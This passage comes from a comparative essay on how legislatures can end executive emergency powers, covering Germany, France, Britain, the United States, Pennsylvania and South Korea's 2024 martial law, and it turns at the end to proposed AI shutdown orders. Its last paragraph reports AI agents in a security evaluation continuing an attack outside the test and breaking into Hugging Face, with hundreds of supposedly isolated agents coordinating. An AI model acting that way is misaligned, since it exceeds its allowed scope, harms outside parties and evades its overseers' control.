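Brüning could have got his taxes through Article 81 if the Bundesrat had agreed. But he could not also have had the house dissolved, since the article applies only if the president has not dissolved it. The Bundestag can also elect another chancellor at any point. No government has used the article, so it is hard to say whether six months would be long enough for a minority government to find a majority, or only long enough for it to do what it wanted.

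These rules would not have saved every Weimar parliament. After the election of July 1932, Article 63 of the Basic Law would have left Hindenburg to choose between dissolving the Reichstag again and appointing the candidate for chancellor with the most votes in the Reichstag, who might well have been Hitler.

### Germany: demands that dissolution cannot answer

The Basic Law did keep revocation on demand for some emergency measures. Under Article 91, the federal government may take command of state police forces if a state cannot or will not deal with a danger to the democratic order, but it must rescind the order whenever the Bundesrat demands. Article 35 applies the same rule to federal measures against a disaster that affects more than one state. If the police are not enough, Article 87a lets the government use the army against organised armed insurgents, but it must stop if either the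 Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it.

Under all three, as under Article 48, the government has to carry out the chamber's demand. But here the demand comes from the Bundesrat, which consists of members of the state governments, so it has no term and the government cannot escape a demand by having the president dissolve it. If the government refused, the Bundesrat could sue it in the Constitutional Court, a remedy the Reichstag majority of 1930 did not have.

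Article 91 had this rule from 1949. The other two date from the emergency amendments that the Bundestag passed on 30 May 1968, by 384 votes to 100. During the decade of argument before the vote, opponents warned of a second Article 48. They had good reason, because a 1960 draft would have let the federal government issue decrees with the force of law. The 1968 version was meant to keep lawmaking with members of parliament, even during a war.

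Under Article 115a, the Bundestag declares a state of defence if an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent. The declaration requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the Bundesrat's consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a Joint Committee of 48 members may act for both chambers. The Weimar committee that sat between Reichstags had no such powers. Two-thirds of the Joint Committee's members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and the rest from the Bundesrat.

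Article 115h forbids dissolving the Bundestag during a state of defence and extends any term that would run out. Under Article 115l, the Bundestag can repeal the committee's laws with the Bundesrat's consent, and the two chambers can rescind other emergency measures or declare the state of defence over. These decisions need only an ordinary majority in the Bundestag, although declaring the emergency took two-thirds. The committee's laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends, even without a vote.

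On paper, this is the most complete repair of the Weimar rules. One obvious weakness is that the Joint Committee itself decides, by a two-thirds vote, that the Bundestag cannot meet. Germany has never declared a state of defence or sent the army against insurgents under Article 87a, so nobody knows how the committee would behave or how quickly the full Bundestag would regain its powers.

### France: a parliament that sits but cannot vote the powers away

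Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 gives the president a broader power than Article 48 did. He may take whatever measures the circumstances demand if there is a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and if the constitutional authorities cannot work normally. He must consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses and the Constitutional Council, but he does not need anyone's consent.

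In return, Parliament meets "ipso jure", or as of right, and the National Assembly "may not be dissolved", according to Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic* (1958). Together these rules would have prevented the 79 days without a Reichstag in 1930. But Article 16 does not give Parliament a vote to approve, extend or revoke the emergency powers, which limits the value of its right to meet.

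A French president has used Article 16 only once, in 1961. Four generals seized power in Algiers on the night of 21 April, hoping to keep Algeria French. President Charles de Gaulle invoked the article on 23 April, and the coup collapsed within days. He kept the emergency powers for just over five months, until 29 September, and used them to set up a military court and lengthen police detention, among other things.

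Parliament met and kept passing laws during its ordinary session, which ran until July. In late summer, while farmers were protesting, deputies wanted to use their right to meet so that they could legislate on agriculture. De Gaulle replied that Parliament could not legislate at a meeting held only because Article 16 was in force. In September the opposition tabled a motion of censure, which would have brought down the government if it had passed. The Assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, asked the Constitutional Council for a ruling. The Council said it had no jurisdiction, and Chaban-Delmas then refused to admit the motion.

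One argument for refusing a censure motion was that censure and dissolution balance each other, so deputies safe from dissolution should not be able to overthrow the government. This made the ban on dissolution a reason to deny the Assembly its main power. In March 1962 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that it could not review the decision to invoke Article 16, or measures taken under it on matters normally reserved for statute.

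The protections therefore worked as written, but they did not make de Gaulle give up the powers once the coup was over. He had strong public support, and his defenders could point out that the war in Algeria and the violence of its diehard supporters continued. Still, it is difficult to argue that France's constitutional authorities could not function in August 1961, because the dispute then was about whether to allow them to function.

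France amended the article in July 2008 (Assemblée nationale, *Constitution of 4 October 1958*, 1958). After 30 days, the president of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the original conditions still apply. After 60 days the Council reviews the question automatically, and it can do so again at any time. If this had been the law in 1961, a small minority could have gone to the Council in late May, and the automatic review would have come in late June, three months before de Gaulle gave up the emergency powers.

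The French reform helps an opposition without a majority, which no revocation rule does. But the French text calls the Constitutional Council's answer an *avis public*, a public legal opinion, though English translations use the stronger word "decision". A president who ignored it would keep his powers unless Parliament removed him from office, which takes the same two-thirds majority the Reichstag would have needed to impeach Hindenburg.

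### Britain: approval within a week

Britain's 2004 Act is the only one of the three with an approval rule. It lets the monarch in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long, make emergency regulations if three conditions are met, which ministers later called a "triple lock". An emergency must have happened or be about to happen, new rules must be needed to deal with it, and the need must be urgent. The regulations may do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including amending other Acts, but they cannot change the emergency powers themselves or the Human Rights Act.

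The minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses have approved them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days. Before then, the two houses can amend or end them by a resolution that takes effect without any action by a minister. Either house can therefore end the regulations by withholding approval in the first week, but once both have approved them, both must agree to end them early.

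If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled within five days. Patrick Mercer, a Conservative member, suggested in committee that 48 hours might suit an emergency better. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 27* (2004), the minister, Douglas Alexander, replied that the five-day limit came from the 1920 emergency powers law. He offered to consider the point, but the limit stayed in the Act.

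The Act does not ban reissue. It states twice that these rules do not prevent "the making of new regulations", so a minister who lost the vote could in principle sign the same text again. One proposed amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days and barred new ones for the same emergency. That would have stopped endless renewal but also cut off regulations that Parliament still wanted. A ban limited to regulations that either house had rejected would have been more precise.

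Reissuing emergency regulations is less useful to a British minister than reissuing decrees was to Brüning, because Parliament must approve each new set within days. This safeguard works only when there is a Parliament to approve them.

### If Parliament is dissolved

The recall rule covers a Parliament that is prorogued (between sessions) or adjourned, but does not mention dissolution. On 21 October 2004, Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, asked the House of Lords to imagine a biological attack two weeks before an election (Hansard, 2004). With no Parliament and no safe way to elect one, he said, the government would rule by regulation without any checks. He did not want future generals to be in the position of the German army under Hitler, obeying a government because it had come to power legally.

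Baroness Scotland, for the government, suggested that the Queen in Council could recall the old Parliament by emergency regulation. The Earl of Onslow said, "I thought that once Parliament was dissolved, it was dissolved," and she promised to check. The government added a duty to consider how Parliament and the higher courts could continue to examine the regulations. But the Act still has no rule for recalling a dissolved Parliament, and her suggestion relies on an untested reading of a very general power.

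The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 made this gap more important. Between 2011 and 2022, an early election normally needed a vote of the House of Commons. According to a UK Parliament committee's report on the bill, it would return the power to dissolve Parliament to the monarch, at the prime minister's request. The Act also bars the courts from questioning how the power is used.

A prime minister who expects the Commons to reject emergency regulations could ask for a dissolution. The regulations would lapse after seven days because neither house could approve them. But a minister could make them again, and since he could not lay them before a dissolved Parliament, the seven days probably would not start until the new Parliament met. Until then, only the 30-day limit would apply, and he could renew the regulations when it ran out. In 2024, 40 days passed between the dissolution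 and the new Parliament's first meeting, so one renewal would have covered the gap.

This is uncomfortably close to what happened in July 1930. It would be harder to do in Britain, because the monarch might refuse the request, the courts could still strike down the regulations as unnecessary or disproportionate, and the new Parliament would have to approve them within a week. A sentence forbidding dissolution while unapproved regulations are in force would still close this gap, and Germany and France both have similar rules.

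Britain's five-year limit on the length of a Parliament has no special protection from emergency regulations. Baroness Buscombe, for the Conservatives, proposed an amendment to stop such regulations from changing the law that set the limit, the Bill of Rights and several other Acts. Hansard's *Civil Contingencies Bill* records her account of the government's view that regulations could not make substantive changes to such laws anyway. Lord Lester, a Liberal Democrat, thought her list an arbitrary substitute for a written constitution. The Lords rejected the amendment by 169 votes to 146 on 16 November 2004, according to UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Bill* (2004). The limit is now in the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022, which is not on the list of laws that emergency regulations cannot amend.

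### Why ministers did not use the Act for Covid-19

Ministers had never made regulations under the 2004 Act before the pandemic reached Britain, and they did not do so then. They imposed the lockdowns in England through the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which had weaker controls on ministers. Its urgent procedure gave Parliament 28 days to approve regulations already in force, not counting time when Parliament was dissolved, prorogued or away for more than four days. Parliament could not amend the regulations, and the minister chose how long they would last.

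The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) sets out the government's reasons for not using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, said that the Act was for a "bolt from the blue", not a threat that people could see developing. Lord Bethell, a health minister, called it a last resort and said that using it when the government had so much warning would have created a serious risk of losing in court. Some witnesses also thought that a law run from London fitted badly with the powers of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments.

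The legal argument was mostly about section 21(5), which several lawyers, including two former Supreme Court judges, thought might be an obstacle if ministers already had equivalent powers. The wording seems more permissive than that. It allows emergency regulations to duplicate an existing law in several cases, including when ministers cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether they can rely on that law. The government's explanation did not convince Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, or another UK Parliament committee. The committee thought the Act could have served as a "stop-gap" while members examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

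A better practical argument against using the 2004 Act was that regulations made under it would have needed remaking every 30 days for as long as the pandemic lasted. Professor King told a UK Parliament committee that renewing the Scottish and Northern Irish powers monthly would have been "even more untenable" than creating them under that Act. The Constitution Committee accepted that Parliament might have had to examine large batches of regulations in quick succession, but concluded that Parliament would have been more involved and that ministers could have accepted similar controls voluntarily.

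By the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2021, ministers had laid 425 sets of Covid regulations. They used the urgent procedure of the 1984 Act for 86 of them, which became law before either house had voted. Parliament had written careful controls into one Act but left another in force that gave ministers many of the same powers without those controls. Stresemann similarly turned to Article 48 when his enabling act lapsed in November 1923. Ministers could also bypass the AI shutdown power proposed in Britain if an older law let them reach the same systems.

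The 2004 Act therefore shows that a government may avoid a strong override by not using the power to which the override applies. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, a call for views ahead of a review in 2027, still describes the emergency powers as a last resort.

### Evidence from many constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared 351 constitutions. They used a six-element index to score the powers that emergency provisions give governments, and sorted the constitutions into six groups.

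Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that after natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. This supports making emergencies hard to declare, as Germany does by requiring a two-thirds vote. But permissive rules may not be the cause, since countries with ruthless governments may also be the ones that write them.

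A third study, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, or 13 per cent, as unlawful under the country's own constitution. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were also more common during recessions, in countries with two legislative chambers, and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency.

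The result for two chambers seems to count against the German and British rules, which both rely on a second chamber as a check. But it comes from few cases, and it may only mean that a government is more tempted to skip the lawful procedure when it needs more people's agreement. A count of unlawful emergencies also leaves out governments that defeat parliamentary control while obeying the letter of the law. De Gaulle's five months under Article 16 and Britain's use of the 1984 Act would probably both count as lawful, and the dissolution of the Reichstag in July 1930 would too, on most readings of Article 25.

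## Votes to end emergencies in the United States and South Korea

Since 1945, governments in the United States and South Korea have fought to keep emergency powers that their legislatures had voted to end, which no government in Germany or Britain has done. South Korea's president gave way less than four hours after the vote. American presidents have nearly always kept their emergencies, because a vote of Congress to end one now needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

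### How Congress lost its majority vote

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying what would happen if Congress ended the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. It found that three other emergencies were also still in force. Its work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a guide for congressional staff. The act requires a president to declare an emergency before using the special powers that many other statutes reserve for one. As first passed, it also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but does not go to the president.

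The act also requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency at six-month intervals. Representative Romano Mazzoli argued in 1975 that this would make Congress face the problem regularly and share the blame. Congress soon stopped holding these reviews. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman had helped lead the original inquiry, reviewed the Iran emergency twice. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until 2005.

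Immigration officials let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa ran out, but the House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse their decision, as a statute allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so the override in the National Emergencies Act was also invalid. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

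Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, said it made little practical difference. He argued that if a majority wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would reach "the same point of impasse" under either form. This was true only because the Court had already struck down the old form. Under the 1976 wording, the majority would have won.

The 1976 rule required 218 representatives and 51 senators to end an emergency if every member voted. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress votes to end it.

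### What happened to the resolutions

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. The table lists the main votes, including those on the tariff emergencies that followed.

| Emergency | Date | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border | February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
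| Southern border | September–October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| Covid-19 | March 2022 | No vote | 48–47 | Died in the House |
| Covid-19 | November 2022 | No vote | 62–36 | Died in the House |
| Covid-19 | February–March 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Signed into law |
| Canada tariffs | April 2025 | No vote | 51–48 | Stalled in the House |
| Worldwide tariffs | April 2025 | No vote | 49–49 | Failed |
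| Brazil tariffs | October 2025 | No vote | 52–48 | Stalled in the House |
| Canada tariffs | October 2025 | No vote | 50–46 | Stalled in the House |
| Worldwide tariffs | October 2025 | No vote | 51–47 | Stalled in the House |
| Canada tariffs | February 2026 | 219–211 | No vote by June 2026 | Stalled in the Senate |

President Donald Trump declared the border emergency in February 2019, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. The declaration let him use military construction funds instead. Both houses voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the first veto, and the Senate fell 7 short on the second. Mathias had suggested in 1985 that Congress could also fall back on its control of spending, but that was little help here because Trump had declared the emergency to get around Congress's decision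 not to fund most of the wall.

The one success came when the president no longer had much reason to resist. President Joe Biden had already announced that he would end the Covid-19 emergency on 11 May 2023, and he signed the resolution on 10 April, which ended the emergency about a month early. If he had vetoed it, Congress would probably have failed to override him, since the House vote was 55 short of two-thirds.

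A resolution to end an emergency may sometimes have worked without passing. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced one against the emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina to suspend minimum wage rules on federal building contracts. Bush revoked the emergency 14 days later, just before Miller could have forced the House to take up the resolution. Some Republicans had also objected to the suspension, so the resolution was not the only pressure on Bush, but it set a date by which his party would have had to take a public position.

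A resolution can fail because most members want to keep the emergency, not because the override is too weak. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five old emergencies that supported sanctions connected with Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. None got more than 30 votes. Most members evidently wanted to keep those sanctions, so a majority rule would have made no difference.

### The tariff emergencies and the House calendar

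On 1 February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over drugs crossing the border from Canada. He used it to put tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian goods under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. In April he declared another emergency, this time over the trade deficit, and imposed tariffs on most of the world.

The National Emergencies Act is supposed to guarantee a quick vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the house then has three days to vote on it. But the Constitution lets each house set its own rules, so a majority can suspend this timetable. Democratic majorities did so in 2019 and 2021. In 2021 the House first exempted only one resolution from the timetable, a measure on Covid-19 by Representative Paul Gosar. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical resolution,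 so the House adopted a broader rule.

In March 2025 the Republican majority adopted a rule under which no remaining day of that year's session counted as a calendar day for resolutions against the February tariff emergency. It passed a similar rule for the worldwide tariffs in April, and in September it suspended the count for both until the end of January 2026. Members who disliked the tariffs but did not want to oppose Trump could vote for these rules as a matter of party procedure, without having to vote on the tariffs themselves.

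On 10 February 2026 the leadership tried to extend the delay until July. Three Republicans joined the Democrats, and the House rejected the extension by 217 to 214. The next day it voted 219 to 211 for a resolution to end the Canada emergency, as USQuery's *HJRES-72* records. Representative Gregory Meeks had introduced the resolution on 6 March 2025, more than eleven months earlier.

By then both houses had voted to end the same emergency, but in separate joint resolutions. The Senate passed Tim Kaine's resolution, listed on Congress.wiki, in October 2025, and the House passed Meeks's in February. The same text has to pass both houses before it goes to the president, and the act does not require either house to take up the other's. The Senate sent Meeks's resolution to its finance committee on 12 February and had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket's *Relating to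 a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*. Even if the Senate had passed it, Trump could have vetoed it, and no vote against the tariffs in either house had come near the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The Supreme Court ended these tariffs on 20 February 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 act did not authorise any tariffs. By then, more than a year had passed since the first declaration, and importers had paid over $100 billion. The ruling went much further than the German State Court's 1931 ruling on the drinks taxes, but did not come much faster. It left the emergency declarations in place, along with any other powers they supported.

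The same day, Trump imposed a new worldwide tariff under another statute, the Trade Act of 1974. British ministers had also chosen between statutes, using the 1984 Act instead of the 2004 Act, but the statute Trump turned to was stricter than the one he had relied on before. It caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them by law. Congress had already written a rule requiring its approval to keep tariffs in place, and the emergency declarations had let Trump avoid it for a year.

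Reformers want the same kind of rule for emergencies in general. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. *Chadha* does not prevent this. Approval would still take a joint resolution, but a president who wants to keep an emergency would sign it. Opponents could end the emergency with a majority in only one house, or by delaying approval past the deadline.

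The House showed in 2025 that the details of a deadline matter. A bill in Congress that year would have let an emergency run for 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. Days when a house is not sitting do not count, and a legislative day lasts until the House adjourns, so a majority that supported the president could stretch the period well past a month. A fixed number of calendar days that neither house could redefine would be safer. In June, the Office of Rep. Roy (2026) published a newer draft under which each renewal would also need an approving resolution that became law.

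### Pennsylvania puts the override in its constitution

Pennsylvania had a case similar to *Chadha* in 2020. Its emergency law let the legislature end a disaster declaration by concurrent resolution. In June the Republican legislature passed a resolution to end the Covid-19 declaration of Tom Wolf, the Democratic governor, and refused to send it to him for signature or veto. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Wolf v. Scarnati* that the legislature had to send it. The court said that an override without the governor might be a good idea or a bad one, but it was "not a constitutional idea under our current Charter".

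The Pennsylvania legislature responded by proposing amendments to the state constitution. It passed them in two successive sessions, as the constitution requires, and voters approved them in May 2021 by about 52 per cent to 48. A disaster declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one earlier without the governor's signature. Once a declaration expires, the governor needs the legislature's agreement to declare a new emergency on "substantially similar facts". Pennsylvania therefore has an approval rule, a revocation rule and a ban on reissue, a combination that none of the national constitutions in this comparison offers.

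The legislature ended Wolf's declaration within weeks, but this was a weak test of its power because he had already lifted most restrictions. A stronger test came in August, when the state health secretary ordered masks in schools under an older disease control law. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck the order down in December because she had no power to issue it that way without a declared emergency. The courts thus stopped the executive from using a different law to get around the vote, but only after children had worn masks for most of the autumn term.

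Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), argues that Pennsylvania and other states went much too far in curbing their governors' emergency powers. He counts sixteen states, with about 43 per cent of the American population, where governors lost such powers after the pandemic. As Pennsylvania's former general counsel, he is hardly neutral, but he knows how these powers work in practice.

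Schwab separates "principled constraints", which make a governor answer for emergency measures, from "structural disablements", which stop the state from acting. He puts automatic expiry and legislative vetoes in the second group. Forty states have part-time legislatures, whose members have other jobs, and before the pandemic, in fourteen states, only the governor could call a special session. Schwab imagines a wildfire in Montana that is 40 per cent contained when the governor's 21 days run out and the legislature has no quorum to extend the emergency. If the governor declares a new emergency, opponents can sue, arguing that it is really the old one. He also argues that a legislature limited to a yes-or-no vote on the whole emergency can block a governor's policy but cannot improve it.

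Schwab also objects that governors win statewide elections, while some legislatures owe their majorities to how their districts were drawn. A party with fewer votes across the state can then end an emergency that most voters support. This objection is fair for ordinary votes in such a legislature. It is weaker against Pennsylvania's amendment, which a statewide majority approved in a spring primary, although Schwab notes that few people vote in those.

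Schwab's wildfire example raises a real problem for any approval rule, but the difficulty is mainly in getting the legislature to meet. Britain deals with this by recalling Parliament, and Schwab recommends automatic sessions. He also suggests closer consultation, review of particular orders, and a popular vote on long emergencies. A deadline for approval is much less dangerous if the legislature has to meet. If it meets without a deadline and can act only through a bill that the governor may veto, the governor in most states can keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Congress has been in the same position with the president since 1985.

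His claim that legislatures can only block is also too strong. In 2021 Kentucky limited its governor's emergencies to 30 days, and after losing in court that August, Governor Andy Beshear called a special session. Lawmakers kept part of his response by extending the emergency until January, but removed the mask requirement for schools. Schwab acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether the new laws have made emergency responses slower or worse.

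### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's rule is the closest modern equivalent to Article 48. Under Article 77 of its constitution, the president may declare martial law but must notify the National Assembly without delay. Paragraph 5 requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it. This threshold is slightly higher than the Reichstag's was, because it takes 151 votes in a house of 300 however many members attend, so the president benefits from keeping members out of the building.

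President Yoon Suk Yeol had been fighting an opposition majority over the budget, as Brüning had in 1930. Fortune (2024) reported that a committee had just approved a much smaller budget than he wanted, and that his approval rating had dropped to 19 per cent. In a televised address late on a Tuesday evening, he declared martial law against "anti-state forces". The times below are approximate.

| Time | Event |
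|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:50 p.m. | Police start closing the Assembly's gates |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces in the Assembly grounds |
| 12:33 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the sitting |
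| 1:01 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| 1:10 a.m. | Soldiers begin leaving the building |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet approves the lifting |

Police let some members through for a while and then shut the gates again. Others, including Woo, the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the walls. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, broadcast his climb live and asked the public to come to the Assembly, and thousands did. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Members shouted at Woo to start the vote, but he waited for the clerks to finish the formal motion because he did not want to give anyone grounds to call the vote invalid.

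The vote did not end martial law by itself. Woo declared it void, but the military said it would remain in force until the president lifted it. Rossiter read the equivalent rule in Article 48 the same way. Yoon went to the military's control room after the vote. When he finally spoke, he said he was waiting for enough ministers to arrive for a cabinet meeting, which the law required before he could lift martial law. That may explain some of the three-and-a-half-hour delay, though he had shown less concern for the cabinet earlier that evening.

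In their indictment of the defence minister, prosecutors later alleged that Yoon told a commander after the vote to carry on, since he could declare martial law a second or third time. Yoon's lawyers disputed this. Article 77 would not have forbidden another declaration, just as Article 48 did not forbid Hindenburg from reissuing the finance decree.

### Why the vote worked

Yoon could not dissolve the Assembly. Earlier South Korean constitutions had given the president that power, but the 1987 constitution removed it. The members elected in April 2024 were due to serve until 2028. The 190 who voted against him at one in the morning therefore did not have to fear an early election, and they would still have been in office to vote on a second declaration.

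President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to use force to stop the National Assembly from voting to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later found that he had ordered commanders to break down doors and drag members out before enough of them had gathered to vote. Many soldiers avoided using force on the crowd, and some commanders stalled or failed to pass orders on. The court said that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

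In May 1980, South Korea's constitution also obliged the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members demanded it. Members planned to vote on 20 May, but on 17 May the army, under General Chun Doo-hwan, extended martial law and kept them out of the building. In Gwangju, soldiers killed hundreds of people who protested. The written rule was much the same in 2024, so the outcome depended heavily on whether soldiers obeyed their orders, as they had in 1980. Courts convicted Chun of insurrection in the 1990s, and the officers sent to the Assembly in 2024 would have known this.

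Martial law is also unusually fragile for an emergency measure, because it works only while soldiers obey plainly extraordinary orders. The South Korean vote gave each soldier a legal reason to stop. But officials collected Hindenburg's taxes and Trump's tariffs through the usual offices, and most would have thought it improper to stop because of a vote that had not yet changed the law.

Yoon also had to think about impeachment, which required 200 votes. The opposition had 192 seats, so it needed eight more votes, and 18 members of Yoon's own People Power Party had just voted to end martial law. A successful vote would suspend him from office immediately, until the Constitutional Court decided the case. Hindenburg could have escaped such a vote by dissolving the Reichstag.

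It is hard to prove that the threat of impeachment made Yoon give way, since it had not stopped him from declaring martial law. Impeachment was also less certain than it looked from the numbers. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korean President Avoids Impeachment* reported that the first vote, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. The Assembly impeached him a week later with 204 votes. Yoon said he had meant martial law as a short warning to the public and had complied as soon as parliament asked. If so, parliament's vote to end martial law achieved less than it seemed to. But a president who only wanted to give a warning had no reason to send soldiers to drag members out.

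By the time President Yoon announced that he would lift martial law, the soldiers had left the National Assembly, his own party had split and the crowd was still outside. He probably backed down mainly because the military operation had failed, with the threat of impeachment making another attempt look hopeless.

### The trials

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence against him (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press). The charges included using his security forces to resist arrest and denying ministers their right to deliberate. Yoon had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several testified that he only told them what he had decided. He notified nine others too late or not at all. A cabinet is supposed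 to restrain a president before parliament has to, and countersignature was meant to do the same in Weimar, but Yoon's cabinet had no time to act.

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, and prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

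In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the High Court reduced his sentence in this case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) adds that the court called the plan highly reprehensible. Had North Korea responded, the Assembly might have voted during a real military crisis without knowing that the president had started it. Far fewer members of his own party would then have voted to end martial law, and perhaps fewer of the opposition. An override depends on what legislators know about the danger when they vote, and in this case investigators needed months to find the evidence.

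### New rules for martial law

The Assembly's first change to the law protected members' access to the building, the point on which it had come closest to failing. Kwon Hyangyeop, a Democratic member, introduced an amendment to the Martial Law Act on 19 December 2024, and the Assembly passed it on 3 July 2025. The amendment bars soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's approval and bars anyone from obstructing members on their way in, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). This gives soldiers a clearer reason to refuse an order, though a commander willing to break the constitution could presumably break this law too.

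In 2026, six South Korean parties proposed a constitutional amendment that would have made martial law lapse immediately if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Assembly would no longer have had to wait for the president to carry out its demand to end martial law. Soldiers can now keep martial law in force by keeping members out of the Assembly, but under the amendment it would have lapsed after 48 hours if they prevented members from approving it.

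If an attack on Seoul during a real war kept the Assembly from meeting, martial law would lapse after 48 hours, when the country most needed it. Germany's Joint Committee exists for such a case, and for South Korea a rule letting members meet elsewhere or vote remotely might be enough. The 48-hour limit would also have left Yoon two days to arrest his opponents in December 2024 if the Assembly had not been able to revoke martial law by vote.

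The Assembly voted on the amendment on 7 May 2026, its first vote on changing the constitution in 39 years. The People Power Party boycotted the sitting, claiming that the proposal was politically motivated because the government planned to hold the referendum alongside local elections on 3 June (The Korea Times, 2026). The amendment needed 191 votes, two-thirds of the 286 members then in office, but only 178 attended. According to *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (Son, 2026), 106 People Power members were absent.

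Woo tried again the next day but gave up when the party began a filibuster. According to fnnews (2026), the party argued that a vote without a quorum counted as a rejection, so the Assembly could not vote on the same amendment again in that session. The opposition was using a ban on reissue to stop parliament from passing a reform meant to restrain presidents.

Woo's successor as speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, wants to prepare a new amendment in 2027, when the country has no national elections. IANS's *South Korea's National Assembly speaker vows push for constitutional revision* (2026) reports that Cho had to deny that the amendment would let President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor, seek a second term. On 3 December 2026, the second anniversary of the declaration, Lee again promised constitutional safeguards against another attempt. Any amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly,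 so the People Power Party can probably block it again.

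## The AI emergency orders proposed in 2026 and who could revoke them

The main American and British proposals of 2026 for shutting down dangerous AI systems would have given lawmakers less control than Article 48 gave the Reichstag. Under both, the government would report an AI emergency order to the legislature, but the legislature would have no vote on ending it. The European Union has had a comparable power since August 2026, and the European Parliament has no vote there either.

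### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running an internal security evaluation that encouraged its models to attempt advanced attacks, and the agents continued the attack outside the test. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the break-in.

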